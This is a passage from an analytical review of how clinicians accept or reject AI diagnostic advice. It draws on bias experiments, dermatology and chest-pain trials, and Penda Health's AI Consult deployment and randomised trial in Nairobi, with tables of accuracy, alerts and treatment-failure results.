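The AI raised clinicians' average accuracy in all nine studies, and in eight the clinicians accepted right corrections more readily than wrong ones. But in five studies the same behaviour would have left poorly represented patients worse off, and in two more it would have made almost no difference to them. The one large gain comes from a study in which seven orthopaedists read 12 X-rays and made only five harmful switches in 50 opportunities.

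These rates might not carry over to a biased tool. Clinicians might spot its errors more easily if the advice is absurd for a certain kind of patient, or less easily if they rarely see such patients. Still, the table suggests that ordinary clinical judgement gives some protection against a tool's errors, but often not enough.

Campagner and colleagues also found that in four of their seven studies, clinicians using AI did worse than the AI alone. They call this a "dominance trap", in which the AI performs much better than the clinicians do alone, and they overrule it without reliably identifying the cases where it is wrong. A manager who saw such figures might tell clinicians always to follow the tool. In the worked example, that would raise accuracy by 10 points for the well-represented patients and lower it by 12.5 points for the others.

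### Where unaided care is weak

So far we have assumed that the clinician alone is right for three patients in four. Suppose instead that the clinician is right for only half, perhaps because of limited training or a lack of tests, while q and r stay the same.

| | Clinician right 75% of the time alone | Clinician right 50% of the time alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Well represented** | | |
| Trusting (a = b = 0.6) | +6.0 points | +18.0 points |
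| Wary (a = b = 0.2) | +2.0 points | +6.0 points |
| **Poorly represented** | | |
| Trusting (a = b = 0.6) | −7.5 points | +3.0 points |
| Wary (a = b = 0.2) | −2.5 points | +1.0 points |

The same biased tool now helps the poorly represented patients, even when the clinician cannot tell good advice from bad, because there are more wrong answers for it to correct and fewer right ones for it to make wrong. With these values of q and r, the tool helps these patients rather than harming them once the clinician's unaided accuracy drops below about 57%.

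Distrust also does more harm in the weaker clinic. A wary clinician there forgoes 12 points of accuracy for well-represented patients, compared with 4 in the stronger clinic. For poorly represented patients, wariness lowers accuracy by 2 points in the weaker clinic but protects them in the stronger one. A health ministry that rejected every tool with uneven errors could therefore harm some of the people it meant to protect, if the alternative was a clinician who was usually guessing.

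There are two reasons to be cautious about this argument. The first is that the clinician and the tool may make the same mistakes. A clinician without a malaria test is more likely to be wrong, but a tool that works from that clinician's notes doesn't have the test result either. If this lowered q from 0.4 to 0.3 in the weaker clinic, the 3-point gain would disappear.

The other concerns who defers. Zewe's MIT News article on the skin-disease experiments, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that the people who deferred most to the AI performed worst without it. That would do no harm if they accepted right and wrong advice equally often, because the more they trusted a tool more accurate than they are, the more they would gain. But less skilled clinicians may give up right answers more easily than wrong ones, because they are less sure why the right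 answers are right. In the weaker clinic, the poorly represented patients would gain nothing if b were a third higher than a. The mammography experiment that Sánchez reviews suggests that b can be very high for inexperienced readers.

A biased tool is more likely to help where unaided care is weak, but a clinic cannot assume that it will. Someone has to find out how often clinicians and the tool are each right for the patients in question, and how often both are wrong about the same patient.

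### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that clinicians never change their answer when the tool agrees with it. This is nearly true in most, but not all, of the studies that Campagner and colleagues collected. In the spinal X-ray study, clinicians changed an answer they shared with the AI in 26 of 288 decisions, and 16 of those changes were from right to wrong. The formula gives an accuracy gain of 11.5 points for this study, but the actual gain was 9.4.

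Agreement with a tool can also harm patients without changing the diagnosis. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a clinician who double-counts evidence the AI also used, as the radiologists in the MIT experiment seemed to, and so becomes too confident. A clinician who suspects malaria because of a fever, and sees a tool suggest it because of the same fever, might skip a test that would have ruled malaria out.

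In this model, advice that contains real information can still make decisions worse. When the overlap in information is moderate, a weak AI does harm and a stronger one helps. A tool whose accuracy varies between patient groups could therefore be strong enough to help with one group but too weak to help with another.

In the worked example, the clinician's unaided accuracy was also the same for both groups, which is often untrue in practice. Clinicians and developers may have learned from the same narrow range of patients, so clinicians may already serve badly the group that the tool serves badly. By the argument above, that would make the tool less harmful to that group. Evidence on whether clinicians' accuracy differs between groups is thin even in dermatology, where the question is obvious. Ding, Chin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy in dermatology across skin tones*, searched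 3,724 articles and included only 16 that compared the accuracy of physicians or medical students on darker and lighter skin.

Counting correct diagnoses treats all mistakes as equally bad, but missing a child's pneumonia is far worse than giving antibiotics for a cold. With the discerning clinician, the poorly represented patients have 60 beneficial switches and about 22 harmful ones per 1,000. If each harmful switch did three times as much damage as a beneficial one prevented, these patients would be slightly worse off than with no tool.

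Finally, the formula assumes that the tool doesn't change the clinician's first answer. In many clinics the suggestion appears before the clinician decides, and a clinician who expects a suggestion may examine the patient less carefully. If this lowered unaided accuracy from 75% to 70%, even the discerning clinician would be right for 75.1% of the poorly represented patients, almost the same as the 75% with no tool.

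### Experiments with deliberately biased tools

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a 2023 JAMA study of how clinicians respond to a biased tool. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. For some cases, participants also saw an AI model's rating of each possible cause.

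Some of the ratings came from a reasonably accurate model and others from models that the researchers had trained to be biased. One biased model, for example, gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the participants also saw a heatmap of the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used. For the age-biased model, the heatmap highlighted signs of low bone density, which should have alerted a clinician that something was wrong with the model.

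AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the results for each condition:

| | Without explanation | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points, nearly four times the gain from the standard model. The heatmaps recovered only about 2 of those points, which was not statistically significant. By the formula, a drop of 11.3 points from 73% means clinicians gave up at least 15% of their right answers when the advice was wrong. Two-thirds of the participants had not known that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics.

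An overall gain in accuracy could hide the harm to some patients. Suppose a tool behaved like the standard model for most patients and like the biased one for the rest. On these figures, clinicians not shown heatmaps would be more accurate overall than with no tool as long as fewer than about one patient in five got the biased advice. Their accuracy for those patients would still fall by 11 points. An editorial published with the study made the same point, that automation bias may benefit patients in settings where a model works well and harm them where it doesn't.

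The researchers chose the bias to be detectable, and it was much cruder than most real ones. The failure to detect it is therefore more worrying, although participants had less reason to be careful with invented advice in an online survey than they would when treating patients. The heatmaps also required clinicians to work out the bias for themselves. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) found that people judging parole cases made fairer decisions when a chart showed them the AI's ethnic bias directly, but that experiment did not involve treating patients.

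In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested whether the wording of biased advice affects decisions. They asked 438 clinicians and 516 members of the public to read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants could send medical help or call the police, and the researchers told them to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

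Some participants had no AI. Others saw output from a language model that was either unbiased or much more likely to suggest calling the police for African-American and Muslim men. The output was worded either as an order ("you should call for police help") or as a description (the model had flagged the call for risk of violence).

The table shows the odds that clinicians would call the police for an African-American man compared with a white man, and for a Muslim man compared with one whose religion the summary did not mention. A value of 1 means no difference.

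| Clinicians' advice | African-American (95% confidence interval) | Muslim (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 (0.60–1.17) | 0.85 (0.60–1.20) |
| Biased, as an order | 1.54 (1.06–2.25) | 1.49 (1.01–2.21) |
| Biased, as a description | 1.12 (0.76–1.65) | 0.79 (0.53–1.18) |

With an odds ratio of 1.54, a clinician who called the police for 30% of white men would call them for about 40% of African-American men in the same situation. The clinicians had shown no such difference without AI, so the tool created the disparity. Members of the public responded to the biased orders in much the same way. Adam and colleagues caution that the baseline test may have missed existing biases, because the summaries stated race and religion explicitly, which may have made participants more careful.

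Descriptions seem to have removed the effect of the bias, but it is unclear whether they made clinicians more discerning or just less trusting. An order to call the police multiplied the odds that clinicians would do so by 2.74 when the model was unbiased and 2.82 when it was biased. For descriptions, the figures were 1.57 and 0.87. Clinicians therefore appeared to be discerning, using the good flags and ignoring the bad ones, but the confidence intervals for the two description figures overlap considerably, with only about 80 clinicians in each group. Members of the public largely ignored both kinds of flag. At least part of the improvement probably came from people paying less attention to the tool, which means they would also have lost some of the benefit of a good one.

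The study measured disparities, not accuracy, so it can't show how many men got the wrong kind of help. It does show that a tool can lead clinicians to treat people unequally when they would not have done so on their own.

### A fair tool that widened a gap

A tool can be equally accurate for everyone and still help some patients more than others. For *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) recruited 389 dermatologists, 459 primary care physicians and other doctors from 39 countries. The doctors diagnosed skin diseases from single photographs, saw an AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. The AI was right for 47% of images and about equally accurate across all skin tones.

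Across all participants, unaided accuracy was about 4 points lower on dark skin than on light skin. Primary care physicians who said most or all of their patients were white included the right diagnosis among their three suggestions 7 points less often for dark skin than for light skin.

With the AI, primary care physicians' leading diagnosis was right for 22% of images of the eight main diseases, up from 13%. But the gap in their accuracy between skin tones widened by 5 percentage points. Dermatologists' accuracy rose from 27% to 36%, and their gap did not widen significantly.

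The result is surprising because the formula predicts the opposite. If a tool performs equally well for both groups, the group that clinicians misdiagnose more often should gain more, because it has more errors to correct. So the physicians probably responded to the advice differently depending on the patient's skin tone. Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists did not know which diseases they could rule out on dark skin, so they were less able to judge whether the AI's suggestion was plausible. In the formula, a may have been lower or b higher for patients with dark skin, even though the tool performed equally well for both groups. The tool may also have repeated more of the generalists' own mistakes on dark skin.

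A gap can widen without leaving anyone worse off than with no tool. Since the average gain was about 9 points and the gap grew by 5, generalists' accuracy on dark skin must have risen by between 4 and 9 points, though less than it did for other patients. Similarly, in the worked example, the accuracy gap between the two groups is wider with the discerning clinician (6 points) than with the wary one (4.5 points), but the poorly represented patients are better off with the discerning clinician (78.75% accuracy against 72.5%). A hospital that judged a tool only by the size of the gap would choose the worse option for these patients.

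Wrong advice did little harm in this experiment. When the AI was wrong, dermatologists and primary care physicians each lost 1.2 points of accuracy, which was not statistically significant, and they replaced a correct leading diagnosis with the AI's wrong one in fewer than 2% of cases. This is partly because the primary care physicians had few correct diagnoses to lose. If 13% of their initial diagnoses were correct, 2% of all cases could be as many as 15% of those correct diagnoses. Participants also saw the correct diagnosis after every image, so they could learn how far to trust the AI.

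### Newer studies in which gaps did not widen

Xu and colleagues, a team that included several of the same researchers, got a different result. They trained the model for the melanoma task to perform evenly across skin tones, and its accuracy differed by only 2.1 percentage points between light and dark skin. Without AI, the 623 lay participants were 3.3 points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. With AI, the difference was 1.7 points and no longer statistically significant, and overall accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%.

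The two studies are less contradictory than they seem. The lay participants deferred to the AI heavily, and someone who always defers matches the tool's accuracy for each group, including any gap between groups, while someone who never defers keeps their own gap. Deferring to a tool that is equally accurate for every group will therefore tend to shrink a disparity, and deferring to a biased one will tend to introduce a new disparity, as happened with the police calls. The generalists in the earlier study chose among the AI's suggestions, so their own weaknesses could still affect the result. The tasks also differed greatly, since deciding whether a mole is cancerous has only two possible answers.

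This makes deference look better than it is. The lay participants lost many right answers when the AI was wrong, and they had no way of knowing that its developers had balanced it, because a balanced model and an unbalanced one look the same to a user.

The main evidence that LLM advice need not widen gaps comes from a small American trial. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 physicians a video of an actor describing chest discomfort after a walk. Half saw a white man and half a Black woman, reading the same script. The physicians answered four questions about the patient's risk and treatment, saw advice from GPT-4, and could then revise their answers. They did not know that the researchers were also studying the patient's race and sex.

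| | Before the advice | After the advice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White male patient | 47% | 65% | 18 points |
| Black female patient | 63% | 80% | 18 points |

The advice helped both groups equally. The physicians were already more accurate for the Black woman, which was the reverse of what an earlier study had found with the same videos, and the gap stayed almost unchanged. (Goh and colleagues suggest that physicians may have been more careful because a researcher was watching.)

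The trial did not test a biased tool, so it does not show what would happen if an LLM gave worse advice for Black women. For the first two questions, all the physicians saw the same prepared answers, whichever patient they had watched. The result therefore shows that physicians did not noticeably respond differently to the same advice depending on the patient. This is useful because such a difference may explain the widening gap among Groh and colleagues' generalists. With one case and 25 physicians in each group, however, the trial could easily have missed a difference of several points.

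Advice can improve care substantially when unaided decisions are poor. On the first question, what to do with the patient now, only 12% of unaided physicians chose the right answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and refer the patient to the emergency department. 62% would have arranged an urgent stress test within two or three days. Much of the improvement came from this question, because few physicians had a right answer that the advice could change to a wrong one.

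That benefit depended on the version of the tool. When Goh and colleagues gave the same case to ChatGPT again in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test. In those instances, its answer would have matched the mistake some physicians had already made.

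## What happened when clinics in Kenya used an AI tool?

The most complete record of clinicians using an AI tool in a resource-constrained health system comes from Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinical officers and other staff see more than 1,000 patients a day. Since February 2024, they have received advice from an LLM through a tool called AI Consult.

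Before using the AI tool, Penda added fixed rules to its electronic records in 2019 and 2020 to remind staff of the guidelines for some common conditions. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, helped by other quality work at the same time. But the rules covered few conditions, and clinicians still made many mistakes in taking histories and diagnosing patients.

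### A button that clinicians had to press

Version 1 of AI Consult gave advice only on request. The clinician clicked a button in the patient's record and chose a long review, a short summary or a treatment plan. The tool then sent the notes, without the patient's name, to an OpenAI model and showed the reply in a text box.

In *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) analysed 258,106 visits from the tool's first eight months and collected the views of 42 staff. Clinicians used the tool in 4% of visits at the start and 47% at the end. They strongly preferred the short summary and gave a thumbs-up to 99.5% of the replies they rated.

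Some staff feared at first that the tool would replace them, but training and help from colleagues seem to have eased this fear. Others skipped the tool because the network was down or the system had frozen. Staff also complained that it recommended drugs not sold in Kenya and had mistaken a local cough syrup for an antibiotic.

Many clinicians decided whether to ask the tool for advice based on how hard the case looked. Six interviewees said they relied on it only for complex or ambiguous cases, and ten said they used it occasionally, often to confirm a decision. Obong'o and colleagues think this habit leads overconfident clinicians to use the tool too little, so that a tool that gives advice only on request misses many of the mistakes it could most usefully correct.

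The argument is plausible, since skipping the tool for an obvious cold is sensible. But Obong'o and colleagues did not test it, because they did not check whether clinicians made avoidable mistakes when they skipped the tool.

### Did clinicians follow bad advice more readily than good?

Penda's own quality team audited 100 early cases and found no unsafe advice. Agweyu and colleagues later independently examined a random sample of 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 in which clinicians had asked for the long review. Kenyan doctors compared the notes written before the advice, the advice itself and the final notes. They judged that 115 of the replies (7.8%) contained harmful recommendations, 37 of them serious.

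An audit of 100 cases found no harmful replies, which would be very unlikely if 7.8% of replies were harmful, so the two teams probably applied different standards. Standards may also have varied within the independent panel, where one doctor accounted for ten of the 37 serious cases.

The panel also found a safety concern in 547 of the clinicians' original notes, most often an unsuitable medicine. The tool usually gave helpful advice, but in 62% of all visits the clinician made no changes in response. Some of these notes needed no change, but in 362 visits the clinician went ahead with a risky plan despite the tool's helpful advice.

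Agweyu and colleagues concluded from these results that clinicians had at least partly adopted 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%) but had acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. This would be worrying, because it would mean that clinicians were more likely to follow the tool's bad advice than its good advice.

The 22% figure is slightly too low because it appears to divide the 118 visits in which the tool reduced a risk by all the notes that contained a risk, including some for which the tool had offered nothing useful. Clinicians had 480 chances to take good advice (118 successes plus 362 missed opportunities) and took 25% of them. The review's abstract also describes all 118 risks as "fully mitigated", although the results section counts 51 of them as only partly mitigated.

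| | Harmful advice (115 visits) | Helpful advice about a risky plan (480 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully adopted, or risk fully removed | 25 (22%) | 67 (14%) |
| Partly adopted, or risk partly removed | 42 (37%) | 51 (11%) |
| No effect | 48 (42%) | 362 (75%) |

A larger problem is that a clinician who ignored the tool completely could produce the same pattern. Suppose the notes contain an unnecessary antibiotic and the clinician leaves them unchanged. If the tool's advice was to keep the antibiotic, that harmful advice appears in the final notes and can count as adopted. If its advice was to remove the antibiotic, that good advice counts as ignored.

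This probably explains part of the difference. The researchers audited the replies rated as serious concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. If 51 of the 67 adopted recommendations were endorsements of this kind, removing them would leave 16 adopted out of 64, or 25%, the same rate as for good advice. The audit covered only the serious cases, so the real number of such endorsements is unknown.

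Endorsing a bad plan can still do harm, because a clinician who had doubts may stop looking for alternatives. This would be false confirmation, as in the pathology experiment described earlier, rather than a harmful switch. The review therefore shows that clinicians left a lot of good advice unused, but it is weak evidence that they preferred bad advice. Penda's follow-up found no patient harmed by the tool's recommendations.

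### Alerts that came without being asked for

Penda rebuilt the tool so that clinicians no longer had to decide when they needed help. From January 2025, version 2 checked every visit in the background. Each time a clinician finished a part of the record, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or prescription, GPT-4o reviewed the notes so far and returned a colour:

- Green meant no concerns and appeared as a tick.
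- Yellow meant a moderate concern and appeared as a bell that the clinician could open or ignore.
- Red meant a safety-critical problem and, as OpenAI describes it, appeared as a pop-up that the clinician had to view before continuing.

In Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, described how a yellow alert helped her find a heart defect in a four-month-old boy. He had a fever and a stuffy nose, and she thought he had a cold. The alert flagged his fast heart rate and included an instruction to check his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed the defect.

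Korom and colleagues describe several design problems that had little to do with the model's medical knowledge. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had usually explained the plan to the patient, and taking it back was awkward. In another early design, closing one red alert could set off the next, so clinicians got repeated pop-ups about notes they had not finished writing. Early versions also gave too many red alerts for missing details of the patient's history, and Penda relaxed the threshold because meeting it would have changed the clinics' routine too much.

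Even the green tick solved a problem. Without it, clinicians sat waiting in case an alert was on its way.

### Alerts left in red

To see whether clinicians acted on the alerts, Penda tracked the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last check of at least one part of the record was red. If a clinician changed a prescription after a red alert, the tool checked it again and would usually return yellow or green.

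Penda gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool recorded its alerts without showing them, so Penda could calculate the same rate for both groups.

At first the alerts made almost no difference. Both groups left 35–40% of visits in red, although Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound. Clinicians may have distrusted the tool, but there were also practical problems. The system slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, so advice came too late. Some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine. Others may have seen the alerts and chosen not to act on them, but the rate does not distinguish between these cases.

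Penda's engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds, and its managers started a coaching campaign. Respected colleagues in each clinic showed others how they used the tool, and training sessions covered real cases in which a red alert had improved a patient's care. Coaches asked clinicians to write their notes while the patient was still in the room. Penda also sent each clinician their left-in-red rate and a comparison with their colleagues' rates, which surprised many of them.

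The rate then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group. Because the technical repairs and the coaching overlapped, the study can't show how much each contributed. The 10% of clinicians with the highest rates improved at first, but their rates rose again towards the end.

A lower left-in-red rate also does not necessarily mean that clinicians relied on the tool appropriately, because the rate falls when a clinician obeys a wrong alert and rises when a clinician correctly overrules one. Korom and colleagues checked the alerts against the judgement of independent physicians, who rated a sample of visits from both groups.

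| Tool's final colour | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error | Visits with an error in tests ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

For diagnosis and treatment, red visits contained more errors, so pushing clinicians to deal with red alerts was reasonable on average. For tests, the colours didn't help identify errors. Even for diagnosis, the physicians found no diagnostic error in more than half of the visits that ended in red. By the end of the study, some clinicians were leaving no visits in red, which may mean that they were excellent clinicians or that they were giving in to every alert.

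The bottom row shows that the physicians judged a third of the treatments the tool marked green to contain an error. A clinician who took the green tick as an all-clear would have missed these errors, which would be an error of omission.

### Did version 2 reduce mistakes?

The coaching was part of a study of 39,849 visits between January and April 2025. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of its staff are co-authors. OpenAI also selected a panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, who rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

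The table covers the main period, which began in March, when the coaching was under way. The error rates are approximate because they are calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to prevent one error.

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
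| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

The tool prevented about one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. These are useful gains for a tool that costs a few cents per patient, but clinicians with the tool still made a treatment error in about half of their visits. (The raters used a broad definition of treatment, which included advice to the patient and plans for follow-up.)

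In the first month, before the coaching, the reductions were only 6% for diagnosis and 4% for treatment, and neither was statistically significant. The model was the same in both periods, so clinicians' use of the advice probably accounts for much of the difference.

Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts. Among those who saw them, the share of visits in which the tool's first check of any part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%. In the other group, it stayed at 45–50%. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign of growing skill, but clinicians may also have learned what to write to avoid a pop-up.

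That possibility also affects the main results, because the physicians judged written notes and never saw a patient. A fuller note can make the same care look better, and by the end of the study, clinicians with the tool typically wrote 600 characters per visit, compared with 490 in the other group. But the physicians also found fewer wrong diagnoses and fewer unsuitable medicines among clinicians with the tool, which longer notes alone would not easily explain.

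Ratings by OpenAI's own models showed a larger reduction in treatment errors, of 19% to 22%. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because clinicians were already writing their notes for an AI to read. The physicians agreed only modestly with one another about which visits contained errors. They did not know which clinicians had the tool, so their disagreements are more likely to have obscured its effect than to have created a false one.

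When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those treated with the tool's help were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not respond. Whether patients seek help elsewhere may also be a poor measure of the quality of their care. Those who received an unsuitable medicine were less likely to do so (8%) than those who received only suitable ones (12%), perhaps because they got the drug they wanted.

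### Two deaths

Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, and two of them concerned deaths.

One patient was a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, whose clinician did not have the tool. It was running in shadow mode, so nobody in the clinic could see its several red alerts recommending closer checks of the heart and lungs. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. That clinician did have the tool, which had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing.

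Korom and colleagues judge that both deaths might have been preventable if clinicians had seen the alerts and followed them. The infant's clinician may never have seen a warning, so the case may not be the fatal example of distrust that it resembles. It happened early in the first month, when red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians had acknowledged them.

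Three other reports describe the opposite weakness, in which the tool failed to suggest anything safer. In one, a woman in the first three months of pregnancy received a drug she should not have taken. In another, the clinician missed a positive test for a stomach infection. The reports do not show whether the clinicians checked less carefully because they expected the tool to catch such problems.

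No report found that the tool's advice had actively caused harm. This is reassuring, but staff usually file a report when something has visibly gone wrong, so Penda might never hear about a case where a clinician followed plausible but wrong advice and the patient went elsewhere.

### The randomised trial

Agweyu and colleagues then ran a trial to test whether the tool helped patients. Between April and July 2025, they randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without version 2 and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis, a harmful prescription or death. Family physicians judged each case without knowing whether the officer had the tool.

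Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). A ratio below 1 means lower odds of treatment failure with the tool.

Patients seen with the tool had more treatment failures, but the adjusted odds ratio favoured the tool because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients seen with the tool but only 9% of the others. If some clinics have sicker patients, the raw totals partly reflect differences between clinics. Adjusting for this is right, but it changes the odds ratio from about 1.08 to 0.77, so the favourable figure depends heavily on the statistical model. The "23% decrease in treatment failures" reported by Michigan Public is based on the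 adjusted figure.

The trial neither showed a benefit nor ruled one out. The interval runs from about 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was optimistic because many primary care patients get better whatever the clinician does. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients.

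The comparison may also have understated the tool's effect. The trial began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the control group had probably just spent weeks using version 2 and may have kept any good habits they learned from it.

As in the earlier study, the notes improved. Expert reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to find the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and the treatment plan (1.71) appropriate when the officer had the tool. But the record system helped officers copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the reviewers may partly have been grading the tool's writing.

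The researchers found little change in the specific treatments they examined. Among patients with a high fever, 76% of those seen with the tool received antibiotics, compared with 79% of those seen without it. The tool also made no clear difference to malaria prescriptions or the treatment of high blood pressure. These groups were small, so the researchers could have missed modest improvements.

### One thousand red alerts

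The trial also provides the best evidence on how clinicians in a working clinic respond to right and wrong advice. Expert physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged whether the advice was safe, whether the officer followed it and whether the officer's decision was justified.

The panel rated 918 of the alerts as safe and appropriate but judged 716 of the officers' decisions unjustified. Agweyu and colleagues published detailed counts that explain these totals.

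| | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Quality of the advice** | | | | |
| Safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| **Panel's view of the officer's decision** | | | | |
| Justified | 180 | 86 | 18 | 284 |
| Not justified | 15 | 487 | 214 | 716 |

Of the 716 unjustified decisions, 701 were failures to follow the advice fully, and the other 15 were cases in which the officer had followed it completely. The total is therefore mostly a count of good advice that officers did not fully use, and it provides very little evidence about automation bias.

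However, it probably exaggerates the problem. In more than two-thirds of the unjustified decisions, the officer had followed part of the advice. For example, an officer might have stopped a dangerous drug but not arranged a follow-up visit. The panel worked from records, which may not mention that a patient refused a test or could not pay for it.

Advice can also be safe without being useful. For example, a recommendation to recheck a child's breathing is safe but unnecessary if the officer has already checked it and forgotten to write it down. Njeri told Michigan Public that the tool's recommendations were helpful about half the time and that the rest were seldom wrong. An officer who sees five or six patients an hour, as she says her team may do, has good reason to skip some of the less helpful recommendations.

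The outright rejections are harder to excuse. Officers completely ignored 206 pieces of safe advice. The panel found 214 of the outright rejections unjustified, and at most 26 of those could have involved neutral or unsafe advice. So in at least 188 cases, or nearly one red alert in five, an officer rejected safe advice for no good reason that the panel could see.

The officers could tell good advice from bad to some extent. They rejected 40% of the unsafe advice outright, compared with 22% of the safe advice. But they fully followed unsafe advice about as often as safe advice (21% against 20%), and they followed 25 of the 42 unsafe recommendations at least partly. These percentages are rough because there were so few unsafe recommendations.

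The trial results count against the earlier claim that clinicians prefer harmful advice. In the review of version 1, clinicians seemed to adopt 58% of harmful advice and 25% of helpful advice. In the trial, officers followed 60% of unsafe advice at least partly, but they also followed 78% of safe advice. The tool had changed and the two panels measured different things, so the figures are not directly comparable. They still suggest that the low uptake of helpful advice in the first review did not reflect a fixed habit among Penda's clinicians.

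### Which failure was more common?

In both sets of records, clinicians wasted good advice much more often than they followed bad advice.

| | Version 1, per 1,000 visits reviewed | Version 2, per 1,000 red alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Followed harmful advice, at least partly | 46 | 25 |
| Did not act on good advice | 246 | 206 |

This is mainly because the tool rarely gave harmful advice. When it did, clinicians followed it more often than not, so a less accurate tool could have caused much more harm with the same clinicians. The table also leaves out the many version 1 visits in which clinicians never asked for advice.

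Over-reliance is the harder of the two to count. A red alert appears only when the tool flags a problem, so the review of red alerts could not include problems that the tool had missed. The review also could not show whether officers examined patients less carefully because they knew the software would check their notes. Wrong advice may also do more harm per case than ignoring a minor suggestion, but none of the studies compared their effects on patients' health.

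The studies provide even less evidence on whether the tool served some patients worse than others. In the review of version 1, the rate of harmful advice was similar across most age groups, at 7% to 10%. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice in 13 of 15 cases among patients aged 40 to 59, compared with 25 of 56 among those aged 18 to 39. That could reflect a real difference in how clinicians treat more complicated patients, but the numbers are too small to rely on. Only 14 of the 1,469 patients were 60 or older. The tool gave no harmful advice for any of them, but with so few cases, it could still be quite unsafe for elderly patients without these studies detecting it.

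All four studies come from one private urban network, Penda, and tested OpenAI models that have since been replaced by stronger ones. Newer models would probably give bad advice less often, but that alone would not make clinicians act on the good advice. Penda is well supplied, with regular audits and a team that could repair the software and coach its users. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinics with weaker care might benefit more, but none of the studies included a public or rural clinic.

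## How do conditions in poorer health systems push clinicians towards trust or distrust?

Most clinics in poorer countries are less well equipped than Penda's, and this can change how much clinicians rely on a tool, however accurate it is. Clinicians are more likely to accept advice when conditions make it hard to check. If conditions make the tool slow or its advice impractical, they are more likely to reject the advice or never open the tool.

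The evidence on this question is thinner than the experimental evidence on automation bias. Field researchers have mostly studied one group of health workers under one set of conditions, without a similar group under better conditions for comparison. In the table, "observed" means researchers recorded the behaviour in the field or workers there described it. "Inferred" means it is a reasonable guess from other evidence.

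| Condition | Likely effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Little training | Accepting advice | Observed in India |
| No senior colleague to ask | Accepting advice | Observed in India, but without a comparison group |
| No confirmatory test | Accepting advice | Inferred |
| Short visits | Accepting advice already on the screen | Inferred from mixed experiments |
| Short visits and extra data entry | Not opening the tool | Observed in Kenya |
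| Slow connections | Frustration and less use | Frustration observed in Thailand, less use inferred |
| Unavailable drugs or foreign guidelines | Rejecting advice | Complaints observed in Kenya, wider distrust inferred |
| Costs passed to patients | Steering patients away from the tool | Observed in Thailand |

### Nobody to ask and no way to check

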